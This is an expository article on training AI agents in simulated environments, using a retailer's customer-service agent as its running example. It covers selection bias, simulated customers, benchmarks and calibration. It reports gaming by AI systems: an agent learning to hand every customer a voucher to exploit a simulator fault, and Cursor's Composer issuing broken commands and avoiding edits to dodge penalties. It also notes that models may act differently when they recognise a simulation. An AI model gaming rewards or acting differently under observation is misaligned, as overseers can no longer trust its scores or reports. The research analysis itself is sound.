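The simulation lemma compares one fixed behaviour in two systems, but training also selects the behaviour, based on results in the copy. Lobel and Parr show that this can double the loss, because the behaviour that would be best for the shop may score too low in the copy by as much as the bound allows, and the behaviour that scores highest there may score too high by the same amount.

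Even if the copy's errors average zero, the version of the agent that scores highest in the copy is likely to be overrated. Suppose engineers train 100 versions, and each would resolve exactly 90% of live cases. The copy's score for each version contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. On average, the highest of 100 such errors is 2.5 standard deviations, or 5 points, above zero. The top version therefore scores about 95% in the copy and appears to meet the retailer's standard, although it is no better than the other 99. With 10 versions, the top one would be overrated by about 3 points, and with 1,000 by about 6.5.

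Some of this error may be due to chance. If an agent succeeds on 90% of tasks and engineers test it on 225 of them, the choice of tasks alone gives its score a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Testing the winner again on new tasks removes the part of the bias that is due to chance. But if the simulated courier always answers enquiries within seconds, a version that relies heavily on them will score too high in every test run in that copy, and the engineers will discover the error only from live cases.

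Real candidates differ in quality, so picking the top scorer still does some good. If true quality also varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top scorer among 100 candidates would appear about 7 points better than average but actually be about 3.5 points better.

Reinforcement learning makes this kind of choice at every update, because it raises the probability of actions that earned a reward in the copy. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) argues that high average accuracy therefore offers little protection. A simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still fail at one crucial step, which the agent can learn to visit repeatedly.

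One proposal is to judge a simulator by the largest difference between a behaviour's value in the simulator and its value in reality, across all the behaviours an agent might adopt. The method looks for the behaviour with the largest difference, corrects the simulator there, and repeats. In simple control experiments, this reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that mattered, and agents trained only in the simulator performed close to the best possible level.

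By this measure, a copy doesn't have to be realistic in every respect. Dann and colleagues give the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static is less faithful but just as useful. The retailer's maintainers should likewise spend more effort on refund rules than on the wording of product descriptions. However, the method needs data from the live system in the situations that the copy gets wrong, and the retailer may not be able to stage those with real customers.

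### Exploiting a single fault

One of 100 versions may score highest because of many small errors in the copy, none of them obvious in any one rollout. Sometimes an agent instead comes to depend on one large error. For example, the copy might mark a case as resolved whenever the agent issues a voucher, whatever the complaint was. A few early rollouts will include a voucher by chance. Because those rollouts score well, training makes vouchers more likely, and after enough updates the agent may offer one to every customer.

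Training strengthens this habit in the same way it strengthens good ones, so the model can learn it without planning to cheat, even though the behavior looks deliberate. Shallow replicas such as those in the Echoverse comparison carry the same risk, because the model can get a confirmation message without completing the task.

Anyone who reads a sample of rollouts will soon notice the vouchers, and the maintainers can correct the rule. Training across many versions of the copy also helps, if some versions lack the fault. When the excess score comes instead from hundreds of small errors, there is no single rule to correct, and the retailer needs a new measurement on live cases. Models may also behave differently in an environment they recognise as simulated, even if its responses are accurate.

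### Where a learned simulator has no data

Ordinary software usually returns an error message when it receives a request its programmers did not foresee, but a language model used in its place will write a plausible response to almost anything. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys simulators that predict in text how an environment will respond to an action. As an agent explores, it reaches situations absent from the simulator's training data, and the simulator's responses diverge from those of any real environment. The paper calls this "hallucination drift" and uses "coverage drift" for the wider problem of agents moving into situations the simulator was not built for.

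Training itself causes this movement. The retailer's records show what last month's agent did. If the new agent starts combining partial refunds with replacement orders, a simulator trained on those records has to predict the shop's response without examples. In 2019 experiments, Janner and colleagues found that prediction error grew as an agent's behaviour moved away from the behaviour that had produced the data, but grew more slowly when the simulator had more data.

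The amount of data a simulator needs depends on how open its environment is. According to the survey, simulators of closed text games stopped improving after about 20,000 recorded interactions. A simulator of an online shop was still improving at 70,000 interactions, and a simulator of software tools was still improving at 160,000.

Accuracy on single steps can also make the copy look better than it is. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which language models identified the correct next state more than 75% of the time but rarely exceeded 65% when they had to follow a whole procedure. A predicted page may also match the real one almost word for word but omit the product the agent was looking for.

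The survey describes two ways to limit the drift. Engineers can keep the simulated state in a database, so that each action becomes a query with a definite result, or they can restrict the form of the simulator's output, for example to a web page that a browser can display. Both leave the language model less to invent. Keeping a free-form simulator faithful while an agent explores is still an unsolved problem, according to the survey. Simulated customers also add errors that a database can't catch.

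### What language models get wrong when they simulate software

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models can simulate software. It has 400 samples from 167 environments, such as a fund-management system and a mobile login service. Each sample gives the model the full stored data, one action, and the code that carries out the action. The model must predict the reply an agent would see and every change to the stored data. Its prediction must exactly match the result of running the code.

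This is easier than simulating a whole rollout because the model doesn't have to reconstruct the current state from earlier messages, and its mistakes don't carry over to the next sample.

The tests covered seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. When an action should have changed nothing, all seven left the stored data correct at least 99% of the time, but they did far worse when the data had to change. The table gives the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro on a larger set, with 100 samples for each number of changes.

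| Changes to the stored data | Reply exactly right | Stored data exactly right |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 61% | 100% |
| 1 | 95% | 81% |
| 2 | 90% | 39% |
| 3 | 96% | 30% |
| 5 | 87% | 5% |
| 7 | 89% | 24% |
| 12 | 45% | 8% |

On samples with five changes, no model got more than 6% right. Accuracy recovered at seven changes, probably because those samples were easier. Liu and colleagues found a similar rise in the original benchmark and traced it to repetitive operations, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar. On that benchmark, letting the models reason before they answered raised their accuracy on state-changing samples only from 10–23% to 19–25%.

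A refund in the retailer's shop might change the payment, the order balance, the customer's account, the stock count and the activity log. When an action changed that many things, these models nearly always got something wrong.

Models often missed side effects. In samples with three or more changes, when a model got the data wrong and the action should have created a new record, the model left that record out 68–79% of the time. One missing record was the log entry for a piece of returned equipment.

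Models also can't predict values that the software generates as it runs, such as the time on its clock. In a login example, one model identified all five changes but failed because its timestamp was off by 34 seconds. Such an error would seldom harm training, so the exact-match scores somewhat overstate the problem. But only 23–28% of the failures with three or more changes involved such a value.

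Some models rejected valid actions by inventing rules. One action recorded three wildlife observations made more than eleven days apart. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates made within the same minute, and three other models rejected ordinary latitudes as invalid. An agent trained on such responses would learn to avoid valid actions.

The most troublesome errors are those the agent can't see. For four of the seven models, at least half of the failures with three or more changes came with an exactly correct reply. In the retailer's copy, the agent would read that the refund had gone through, but the simulated database wouldn't contain it. A verifier that checks the database would fail this correct rollout, while one that reads only the conversation would pass it. If the case continued, the copy would work from the wrong balance.

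The benchmark gets its reference answers by running the code, so they don't depend on a language model's judgment. Using a second model as the grader would be circular, because it would also have to simulate the software, and models tend to make the same mistakes. Four of the seven models gave the returned equipment the same wrong status, which sounds natural but does not appear in the code. Any of those four would probably have accepted that answer if it had been the grader.

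In follow-up work, Liu and colleagues trained a small model as a simulator and used it in a system that generates practice environments. The number of environments passing a quality filter rose from 191 to 204, but they acknowledge some circularity because the filter resembled the data that the small model had trained on. The retailer can check a simulator of its order software by running that software, but it has to check simulated couriers and customers against records from the live shop.

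### Shorter rollouts

Errors build up with each step, so one remedy is to simulate fewer steps. The method that Janner and colleagues introduced in 2019 starts each simulated rollout from a situation recorded in the real environment and continues for only a few steps. The retailer could start from the eighth message of a real refund case and simulate the next three actions. With a 1% error rate per action, 3% of these short rollouts would contain a wrong response, compared with 26% of the long ones.

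They tested the method on simulated robots, with a physics program as the real environment and a learned model as the copy. For a hopping robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, though single-step rollouts gave much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps gave worse results, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from. With short rollouts, the agent's returns in the learned model closely tracked its returns in the real environment, so the agent had apparently found few errors in the model to exploit.

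The method remains standard. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends it and notes that real data is still essential as a check on the simulator's bias, even with 5 to 20 simulated steps for every real one.

Short rollouts also have a drawback, because three actions rarely finish a case. Training therefore needs an estimate of how well the rest would go, and that estimate can also be too high. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) found that this overestimation became the main problem when an agent learned only from stored records and received no penalty for going beyond them.

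The Neubay method lets each rollout run until the simulator seems unreliable. It trains an ensemble of 100 simulators on the same records and stops a rollout when their predictions disagree more than they ever did on the recorded data. Rollouts commonly ran for 64 to 512 steps. The average score across 12 sets of robot-movement data was 80.1. With a stricter limit, which 10% of the recorded data would have exceeded, the score fell to 22.5 because the agents' estimates of future reward were far too high. Reducing the ensemble from 100 simulators to 5 lowered the average from 80.1 to 65.9.

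These results don't establish that long rollouts are better in general. The best method that discouraged unfamiliar actions averaged 83.6 on the same data, and on a set of maze tasks Neubay scored 28.8, while the best other simulator-based method scored 64.9. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings for each dataset by testing agents in the true environment. The retailer could do that only by testing unproven agents on its customers.

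More recently, *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) compared simulated rollouts of 10, 25 and 50 steps for training robots, and the 50-step rollouts gave the best results. The best length evidently depends on how accurate the simulator is and how much training must rely on estimates of what happens after the last simulated step.

### Disagreement as a warning

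Neubay depends on the idea that simulators trained on the same records will make similar predictions where data is plentiful and different ones where it is scarce. Janner and colleagues note that researchers were already using ensembles of simulators in 2017 and 2018 to stop agents from exploiting errors in learned simulators. The idea works well in simple cases. Ni and colleagues ran a small test with two options, one of which was missing from the data, and the ensemble's predictions varied roughly ten times as much for the missing option as for the other.

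Disagreement predicts error less well over long rollouts. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.56 between disagreement and actual error one step ahead, falling to 0.22 by the fifteenth step. Across all steps pooled together, the step number predicted error as well as disagreement did.

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examined a simulator of a four-legged robot and found that disagreement among ensemble members ranked the errors correctly but understated their size, even one step ahead. This was partly because the released software was designed to start every member's next step from the ensemble's average prediction, so the members could not drift apart as the real error grew. Letting each member continue from its own predictions partly corrected the understatement.

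Disagreement is therefore more useful for deciding which simulated steps to discard or inspect first than for estimating how wrong they are. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses disagreement to decide when to cut rollouts short while training the simulator itself. This method matched the accuracy of fixed 32-step rollouts with less computation.

Apart from the two-option test, these experiments involved robots or similar physical tasks, where the state is a list of numbers or an image. The retailer could try something similar by having several language models simulate the same courier's reply and ending the rollout when their answers differ on what should go into the database. But this could miss errors that the models share. In the EnvSimBench example of the returned equipment, four models gave the same wrong status.

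## When the copy includes simulated people

The retailer's customers are much harder to copy than its order software. One customer with a broken mug sends a photo and the order number, another writes "it came smashed" and waits, and a third asks for a refund, then prefers a replacement, then stops answering. Li and colleagues note in their survey of simulators that users behave partly at random, follow their own preferences and leave out much of what they want. The shop's records help only partly, because conversation logs show what users wrote but usually not why they wrote it or what they thought of the reply, as Phan, Huynh and colleagues point out in *MIMESIS* (2026).

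### Instructing a model to play a customer

To simulate a customer, engineers usually give a general-purpose language model a written role. For the broken mug, the role might contain a goal (a refund for one mug), some facts (a name, an email address, an order number and a delivery date) and a manner (impatient, short messages, no greeting). It can also list what the customer doesn't know, such as the deadline for returns. Under standing rules, the model must reveal facts only when the agent asks, invent nothing, and end the conversation with a fixed signal once it has reached the goal. The agent sees only the customer's messages.

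Maintainers can write these roles by hand or take them from records. In *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads a real conversation and writes the role as a summary of the user's intent, behaviour, tone and persona. A model that is only told to act as a user tends to write wordy, over-cooperative messages. Phan and colleagues attribute this to the models' original training, which rewards them for being helpful and explicit. Those qualities suit a service agent, but a customer with a smashed mug doesn't typically have them.

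### Simulated customers compared with real ones

Two research groups tested simulated customers on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. A program checks the database after each conversation.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, first changed only the model that played the customer. The agent, GPT-4o, solved 67.0% of the 115 retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. If the retailer's maintainers upgraded the customer model in the same month as the agent, they could easily mistake a difference of that size for an improvement in the agent.

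The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in nearly every participant group. Each person played the customer in four tasks from a pool of 18. The pool covered six levels of difficulty, from tasks the agent had never solved in five runs with a simulated customer to tasks it had always solved, so its average with simulated customers was 50%. With American participants it was 45.2%. The differences at individual levels were larger and went in both directions. On the tasks the agent had never solved with simulated customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On the tasks it had solved in three runs out of five, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. The average gap across the six levels was 15.1 percentage points.

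Some of the gap at the extremes may be due to chance, since an agent with a 20% chance of solving a task will fail all five runs about a third of the time. Chance is a weaker explanation for the shortfall in the middle, although each level had only three tasks.

The errors also varied across groups of speakers. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with American participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% with those who spoke African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The average gap between simulated and real results was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among people aged 18 to 34, success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, with no statistically significant differences between countries. A retailer that tested only with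 simulated customers would probably miss the dialect gap, because its average score wouldn't show how the agent performs with customers the copy doesn't represent.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on all 165 τ-bench tasks. Three separate groups of participants did the tasks, which made it possible to measure how much people differ. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It scored higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

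This may be because simulated customers write differently from people. In the transcripts, only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages as a customer were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% contained polite wording, compared with 15.3% of people's. Simulated customers also included more details and rarely accused the agent of anything. On a 100-point index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while the groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models were not reliably more similar to people.

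The simulators also rated the experience more generously than people did. After each conversation, participants rated the agent, and GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher by 18% of the scale overall and by 55% for how human the agent seemed, but it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. Participants considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check to be successes. They couldn't see the database, so some of them may have believed an agent that had changed the wrong thing. But the check can also reject a valid solution that its designers didn't foresee.

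Better instructions don't easily fix these differences. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote a simulator's role to reflect their findings, some features moved closer to human behaviour, but the overall index on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues had more success instructing the simulator to be less polite, which reduced the gap for some of the worst-represented groups.

People paid to play customers are also only imitating real ones. In 45 failed conversations with people, Seshadri and colleagues blamed the participant alone for 62.2% of the failures, compared with 40.0% for simulated customers. Some participants may have skipped part of a written task, whereas a real customer with a broken mug is unlikely to forget the complaint. So although the human scores are a better reference than the simulated ones, they are not measurements from a live shop.

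Customers also decide whether to believe the agent. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, compared language models with published results for 50 people who saw the start of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The closest model's reliance rates differed from the human rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points. This was a single small study of older open models, but a simulated customer who accepts every answer would introduce the same kind of hidden error into the simulated shop.

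### Broken instructions behind a good score

A simulated customer can depart from its role without affecting the agent's result. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) had seven language models play the user in 375 customer-service tasks in telecoms, airlines, retail and banking, always with GPT-5.5 as the agent. Another model checked whether the user followed its private instructions in each conversation. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, depending on which model played the user. In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the user had broken at least one instruction.

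The simulated users' most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it. One telecoms customer opened with a name and phone number, which removed the first step of the task. Such disclosures changed the agent's success rate by only about 4 points on average, and the direction varied, whereas success fell by about 52 points when the user abandoned or changed the goal. The success rate is therefore useful for detecting users who lose track of the goal, but not for detecting early disclosure, even though early disclosure shortened the agent's work. In successful cases with early disclosure, the agent made about one fewer tool call and asked fewer questions.

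In another successful case, the simulated customer claimed to have turned off a phone's airplane mode, but the phone's state had not changed. A program could catch that fault, but the model that checked the conversations sometimes missed such faults. Of 54 conversations in which the user failed to carry out a required action, 23 passed every written criterion.

UserProxyBench measures how well simulated people keep to their assigned roles, not how closely they resemble real people. Some real customers give their order number in the first line, so a copy in which nobody did would also be unrealistic. Jain and Sandhu also did not train any agents, so their results show that the practice changes but not what an agent learns from it.

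### The agent that never had to ask

Suppose every simulated customer in the retailer's copy opens with an order number. The agent looks up the order at once, so it asks for the number in almost no rollouts. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only actions that the agent tries, and in this copy asking for the number would earn no extra reward. After training, the agent resolves 98% of cases in which it has the number and 70% of cases in which it has to find the number out, so it scores 98% in the copy. If 30% of real customers leave the number out, it resolves 0.7 × 98 + 0.3 × 70 = 89.6% of live cases, well below the standard. The verifier can't reveal the problem, because no simulated customer leaves the number out.

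One experiment suggests that adding customers who say less may not be enough to fix this problem. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, trained small agents with a cooperative simulated user, then hid about 40% of the sentences in the user's replies. A 4-billion-parameter agent fell from 53.9% to 41.2% on the retail tasks of τ²-Bench, and from 85.5% to 74.6% on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks. The same model without this training lost 14.7 and 8.3 points, so practice with talkative users can't explain most of the fall.

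Agents that practised with the incomplete replies handled them no better than the other agents, beyond the variation between repeated runs. Telling the agent that replies might be incomplete didn't help either. On ToolWOZ, it then asked questions five times as often after a hidden sentence, but its success rate barely changed because it often failed to recognise which detail was missing. Bao and colleagues had more success by having the agent write down, before each action, what the task needed and what was still missing, and by training it on comparisons between attempts that had reached the same situation. On ToolWOZ, a 2-billion-parameter agent trained this way scored 76.8% with incomplete replies, compared with 72.0% under ordinary reinforcement learning.

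In these experiments, the user had given the information and believed the agent had received it. A direct question may work better with a customer who hasn't looked for the order number. The retailer should still check whether practice with quieter customers improves the agent's questions.

### Agents that fit one simulator

Dialogue researchers faced the same problem before language models could play customers. *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016) explains that simulators are needed because reinforcement learning from scratch takes more conversations than real users can supply. The paper proposes training a system with simulated users first, then letting it continue learning from real ones.

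Many early simulators followed handwritten rules. Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues (2018), in *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, compared a rule-based simulator with one that learned from recorded conversations about restaurants. They trained a dialogue system with each simulator, then tested it with the other simulator and with real users. The system trained with the learned simulator did better in both comparisons. Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, extended the approach to six simulators and asked people to rate the simulated conversations and try the trained systems. *ConvLab-3* (2022), a toolkit for building dialogue systems, includes a similar test. A system trained with a rule-based simulator did very well only with that simulator, while one trained with a learned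 simulator did best with two learned simulators and only slightly worse with the rule-based one.

If training also changes the simulated user, and the two models are rewarded only for completing a task together, they can settle on wording that works between them but that no person would use, a problem researchers call language drift. Joint training doesn't always cause it. In *Transferable Dialogue Systems and User Simulators* (2021), human assessors judged the simulated user more human-like after joint training in 70.5% of comparisons.

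*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) describes a simulator that earned rewards when a language-model judge found it natural. Training on this reward made its conversations less natural and easier to tell from real ones. The researchers prevented this by using a model that they repeatedly retrained to distinguish simulated conversations from real ones. The retailer can avoid the problem more simply by keeping the customer model fixed while the agent trains.

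A fixed simulator still has habits that an agent can exploit. In one *LOGIGEN* (2026) experiment, an agent practised with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the simulated user, set to give nearly the same response each time. The agent's score with that user stayed high throughout training, but its score on retail tasks with GPT-4.1 as the user peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. An agent that practised with a more varied version of DeepSeek-V3.2 earned lower rewards in training but eventually did better with GPT-4.1. Training with the less varied user had again selected behaviour that the copy overrated, this time because the simulated user was faulty.

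The most direct evidence about people comes from Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant that differed only in the simulated user, which was either a language model instructed to play a role or the same model fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. Then 283 people wrote blog posts, stories or personal statements with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn. Language-model judges also scored the assistants out of 100 in conversations with both simulators.

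| Assistant trained with | Score with role-playing user | Score with fine-tuned user | People preferred it to the untrained assistant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No simulator | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

The assistant trained with the role-playing user gained 20 points with that user but had no measurable gain with people. Its gain was 12 points with the unfamiliar simulator, which exposed much of the overestimate but not all of it, perhaps because language-model judges had also supplied the rewards in training. A second simulator is a useful check, but an agent can pass it even if people would find the agent no better. Using a larger model as the simulated user produced a significantly better assistant only when that model was fine-tuned rather than role-playing.

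These were writing tasks, where success depends heavily on the conversation. On a separate benchmark, Suh and colleagues found no significant advantage for the fine-tuned simulated user in mathematics or coding. Handling a refund falls between these two kinds of task, because the database has a right answer but the agent must get the facts from the customer.

Phan and colleagues at Meta trained a simulator, MIMESIS, on human conversations and on 13 awkward habits, such as hiding requirements and refusing to answer clarifying questions. When tested with nine unfamiliar simulators and no people, agents trained with MIMESIS scored higher under all nine than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the simulator, averaging 29.5 against 26.1. Phan and colleagues also report that purpose-built simulators came closer to the success rate with people on τ-bench. But their figure for people, 63.6%, comes from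 Zhou and colleagues, who measured it with GPT-5.2. Phan and colleagues describe their own agent as GPT-5.5, so the comparison may mix two agents.

What a model learns from simulated users can still carry over to real people. According to Li and colleagues' survey, a mid-sized model trained this way in a system called UserRL outperformed proprietary models, and tests with real people confirmed the result.

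### Learning from live users at Cursor

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, uses real users' responses to train its coding model, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that simulated coding environments work very well for training because engineers can copy a computer closely, but that the person directing the model is much harder to copy. Using live responses removes the error that a simulated person would introduce.

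Each cycle starts with billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from users' interactions with the current version. Cursor converts the users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it for any decline, and releases the new version. This takes about five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the version being trained. Live rewards are noisy and training on them takes large batches, and using older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour beyond the point where it helps.

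The company measured the effect with A/B tests, which give different users different versions at the same time. For Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delay fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The improvements are small, but unlike the results of the simulator studies, they were measured with people doing their own work.

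Composer also found ways to game the live reward. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid tool command. Composer began to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. The engineers then counted those examples as failures. Later, part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of attempting a risky edit. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until the engineers noticed and changed the reward.

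In the second case, Cursor's reward gave Composer too much reason to ask questions, whereas the retailer's simulated customers gave its agent no reason to ask for an order number. Training with real users avoids the errors in a simulated person, but engineers still have to turn what users do into a number. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide on a live system because users who want working code will object, but this protection works only if those objections affect the reward. For example, if the retailer rewarded its agent whenever a customer didn't write again, an agent that made people give up would score well.

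### Choosing between them

Cursor's method suits a product with huge traffic, quick feedback and mistakes that users can undo. The retailer gets only about 70 cases in five hours. A coding user usually responds to an edit within an hour, while a customer may not notice a missing refund until next month's bank statement. Until then, a bad version of the agent would pay wrong refunds and might change how customers contact the shop.

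Simulators make testing fast and repeatable. The retailer can test two versions of its agent on the same impatient customer a hundred times, and can try a dangerous change before anyone depends on it. Jain and Sandhu estimate that running one of the more faithful simulated users through 64,000 conversations costs only about $1,100. A simulator can also rank agents correctly while overrating them all. If it adds ten points to every version's score, the retailer will still choose the best version but can't tell whether that version meets the 95% standard.

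Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check the ranking. The ranking can be wrong if the simulated user favours one agent. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted ten faults in simulated users, such as pursuing the wrong goal or approving broken work. Four existing sets of measures detected at most six, and none detected favouritism towards one agent. Their new set detected all ten, but they had designed it to close the gaps they had just found.

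They then used it to compare six simulators on 351 real work sessions. One simulator best reproduced the ranking of agents, but a different one behaved most like the real users. The retailer may therefore need one simulated customer for choosing between versions and another for practice, and may need to check each against real conversations for the purpose it serves.

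## How the copy falls behind, and how people keep it current

A copy that matched the shop in January can be wrong by March even if nobody has touched it. Suppose the records show parcels taking four days to arrive, but parcels in the copy take three. The courier may have slowed down, which is a change in the live system. More customers on remote islands may be ordering, which is a change in the users. Drivers may have started logging deliveries the next morning instead of at the door, which changes the records but not the deliveries. Or a maintainer may have typed the wrong number into the copy at the last update.

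Each cause needs a different response. If the courier is slower, the maintainers should raise the delivery time. If island orders have increased, they should change the mix of addresses and leave each route's delivery time alone. If only the logging has changed, raising the delivery time would make a correct copy wrong. If the cause is a typing error, they should restore the old number and check whatever else changed in the same edit.

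The same causes occur in oil refineries, where engineers plan production with simulation models. *Next-gen digital twins* (Malik and Wicmandy, 2026) lists fouled equipment, ageing catalysts, variable crude oil and drifting instruments as reasons these models lose accuracy. Of these, only drifting instruments alter the measurements rather than the plant. The errors grow slowly, so staff may accept them as normal variation.

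### The arithmetic of staleness

If three relevant changes reach the shop each week and the maintainers refresh the copy every four weeks, the number of missing changes climbs from zero to twelve before each refresh resets it. On average, the copy lacks six changes. With *r* changes a week and *T* weeks between refreshes, the average is *rT*/2 and the maximum is *rT*, so halving the interval halves both. If preparing a refresh takes a week, the copy is still missing three changes right after each refresh, and the average rises to nine.

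The agent can be further behind than the copy, because it keeps what it learned until the next training round. If it trains right after an instant refresh of the copy, it goes live up to date and is twelve changes behind when the next version replaces it. If it trains just before the refresh, it starts twelve changes behind and ends twenty-four behind. On average, the agent is six changes behind on the first schedule and eighteen on the second, for the same amount of work.

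Suppose a fully up-to-date agent resolves 98% of cases and each missing change lowers that rate by 0.3 percentage points. An agent trained right after the refresh averages 96.2% over the four weeks and meets the standard, although it drops below 95% in the last five days. An agent trained just before the refresh averages 92.6% and does not meet the standard.

Changes to the live system come at irregular intervals, and some matter more than others. A new returns policy may affect more cases than eleven smaller changes combined. The maintainers usually know about such a change in advance, so they can add it to the copy on the day it takes effect and leave smaller changes for the regular refresh.

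### Calibration as an inverse problem

When the maintainers run the copy, they set a cause, such as the delivery time, and the copy calculates an effect, such as the number of complaints. Calibration is an inverse problem because it starts with measured effects and infers the causes that would produce them. A common method chooses the parameters *θ* that minimise Σ(*yᵢ* − *ŷᵢ*(*θ*))², the sum of squared differences between the measurements *yᵢ* and the copy's outputs *ŷᵢ*(*θ*).

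The National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) warns that such a problem may have no solution, more than one, or one that shifts a lot when the data contain small errors. Suppose 6% of orders lead to a complaint about lateness. The copy matches that figure whether 10% of parcels are late and 60% of the affected customers complain, or 20% are late and 30% complain. But if the retailer planned to send a voucher to everyone with a late parcel, the second version would predict twice the cost. The retailer would need delivery times, not just complaint records, to tell which version is right.

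Rare cases cause the instability. If a problem comes up twice a month, one extra case raises its measured rate by half, and maintainers who adjust the copy after every such change will fill it with noise.

### The wall in the wrong place

Sometimes no parameter values are right because the copy has the wrong structure. This happens in the radio-network simulators described earlier when a wall is slightly out of place. In *Calibrating Wireless Ray Tracing for Digital Twinning using Local Phase Error Estimates*, Ruah, Simeone and colleagues (2023) tested this with a transmitter and a receiver between two walls, so that the signal arrived by one reflection from each. The two waves arrived in step and reinforced each other in the true layout, but one wall in the copy was off by 0.4 of a wavelength, about 2 cm, so the waves there arrived out of step and cancelled.

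Calibration could adjust only the walls' material properties. More reflective walls strengthen both waves, but the waves still cancel. One method compared only the power of the signals and ignored the waves' timing. When it could not separate the two paths, it compensated by making the walls too reflective.

Another method assumed that the copy's timing was correct. Its estimate of the received power was wrong by about 25% when the measurements covered a narrow band of frequencies, and by about 80% with the widest band. The wider band supplied much more data, but also more evidence of a timing error that the method could not represent.

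Ruah and colleagues solved the problem by adding an unknown timing correction, or phase error, for each path. Their method alternates between estimating the corrections with the materials held fixed and fitting the materials using those corrections. This reduced the power error to about 0.2% for all but the narrower bands. The wall stays in the wrong place in the model, but the corrections compensate for the error.

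They also tried the methods on a three-dimensional model of a London university campus, calibrating with the receiver in one position and predicting the signal elsewhere. With the most severe timing errors, the new method's predictions were within 1% of the true power throughout the covered area, while the method that relied on the copy's timing was off by about 100% in most places without a direct line to the transmitter. All the measurements were simulated, so the researchers knew the right answers. A real street would also contain errors other than small displacements.

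The same problem occurs outside radio. *Posterior Geometry and Identifiability in Multi-Response Bayesian Calibration* explains that simply minimising the difference between simulation and measurement attributes every error in the model to its parameters. Climate modellers often compromise between measurements their model cannot match all at once. *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models* (2026) warns that this can bias the parameters, and proposes detecting the inconsistent measurements and leaving them out of the calibration.

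A copy of a shop can contain the same kind of error as a misplaced wall. Suppose half of the shop's parcels come from a southern warehouse and take two days, and half come from a northern one and take six. If the copy has only one warehouse, calibration sets the delivery time to four days, which is wrong for every parcel. The agent then learns to tell customers on day five that their parcel is late, even though parcels from the northern warehouse aren't due until day six.

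The maintainers can detect this from the errors that remain after calibration. Every northern parcel arrives two days later than predicted and every southern one two days earlier, whereas random errors would scatter. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding a correction term when the remaining errors form a pattern like this. According to *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models* (2023), another sign is that different parts of the data give incompatible parameter values, which here are two days and six days.

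Adding a correction of two days for northern orders would fit the records even if nobody knew about the second warehouse, but it would stop working as soon as the retailer moved its stock. Corrections can also be hard to separate from parameters, since four days plus a correction of two gives the same prediction as six days with no correction. *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models* therefore describes a cycle in which people calibrate the simulator, study where it still fails, improve it and calibrate again. Software can do the fitting, but people have to discover missing details such as the second warehouse.

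### How often researchers update their copies

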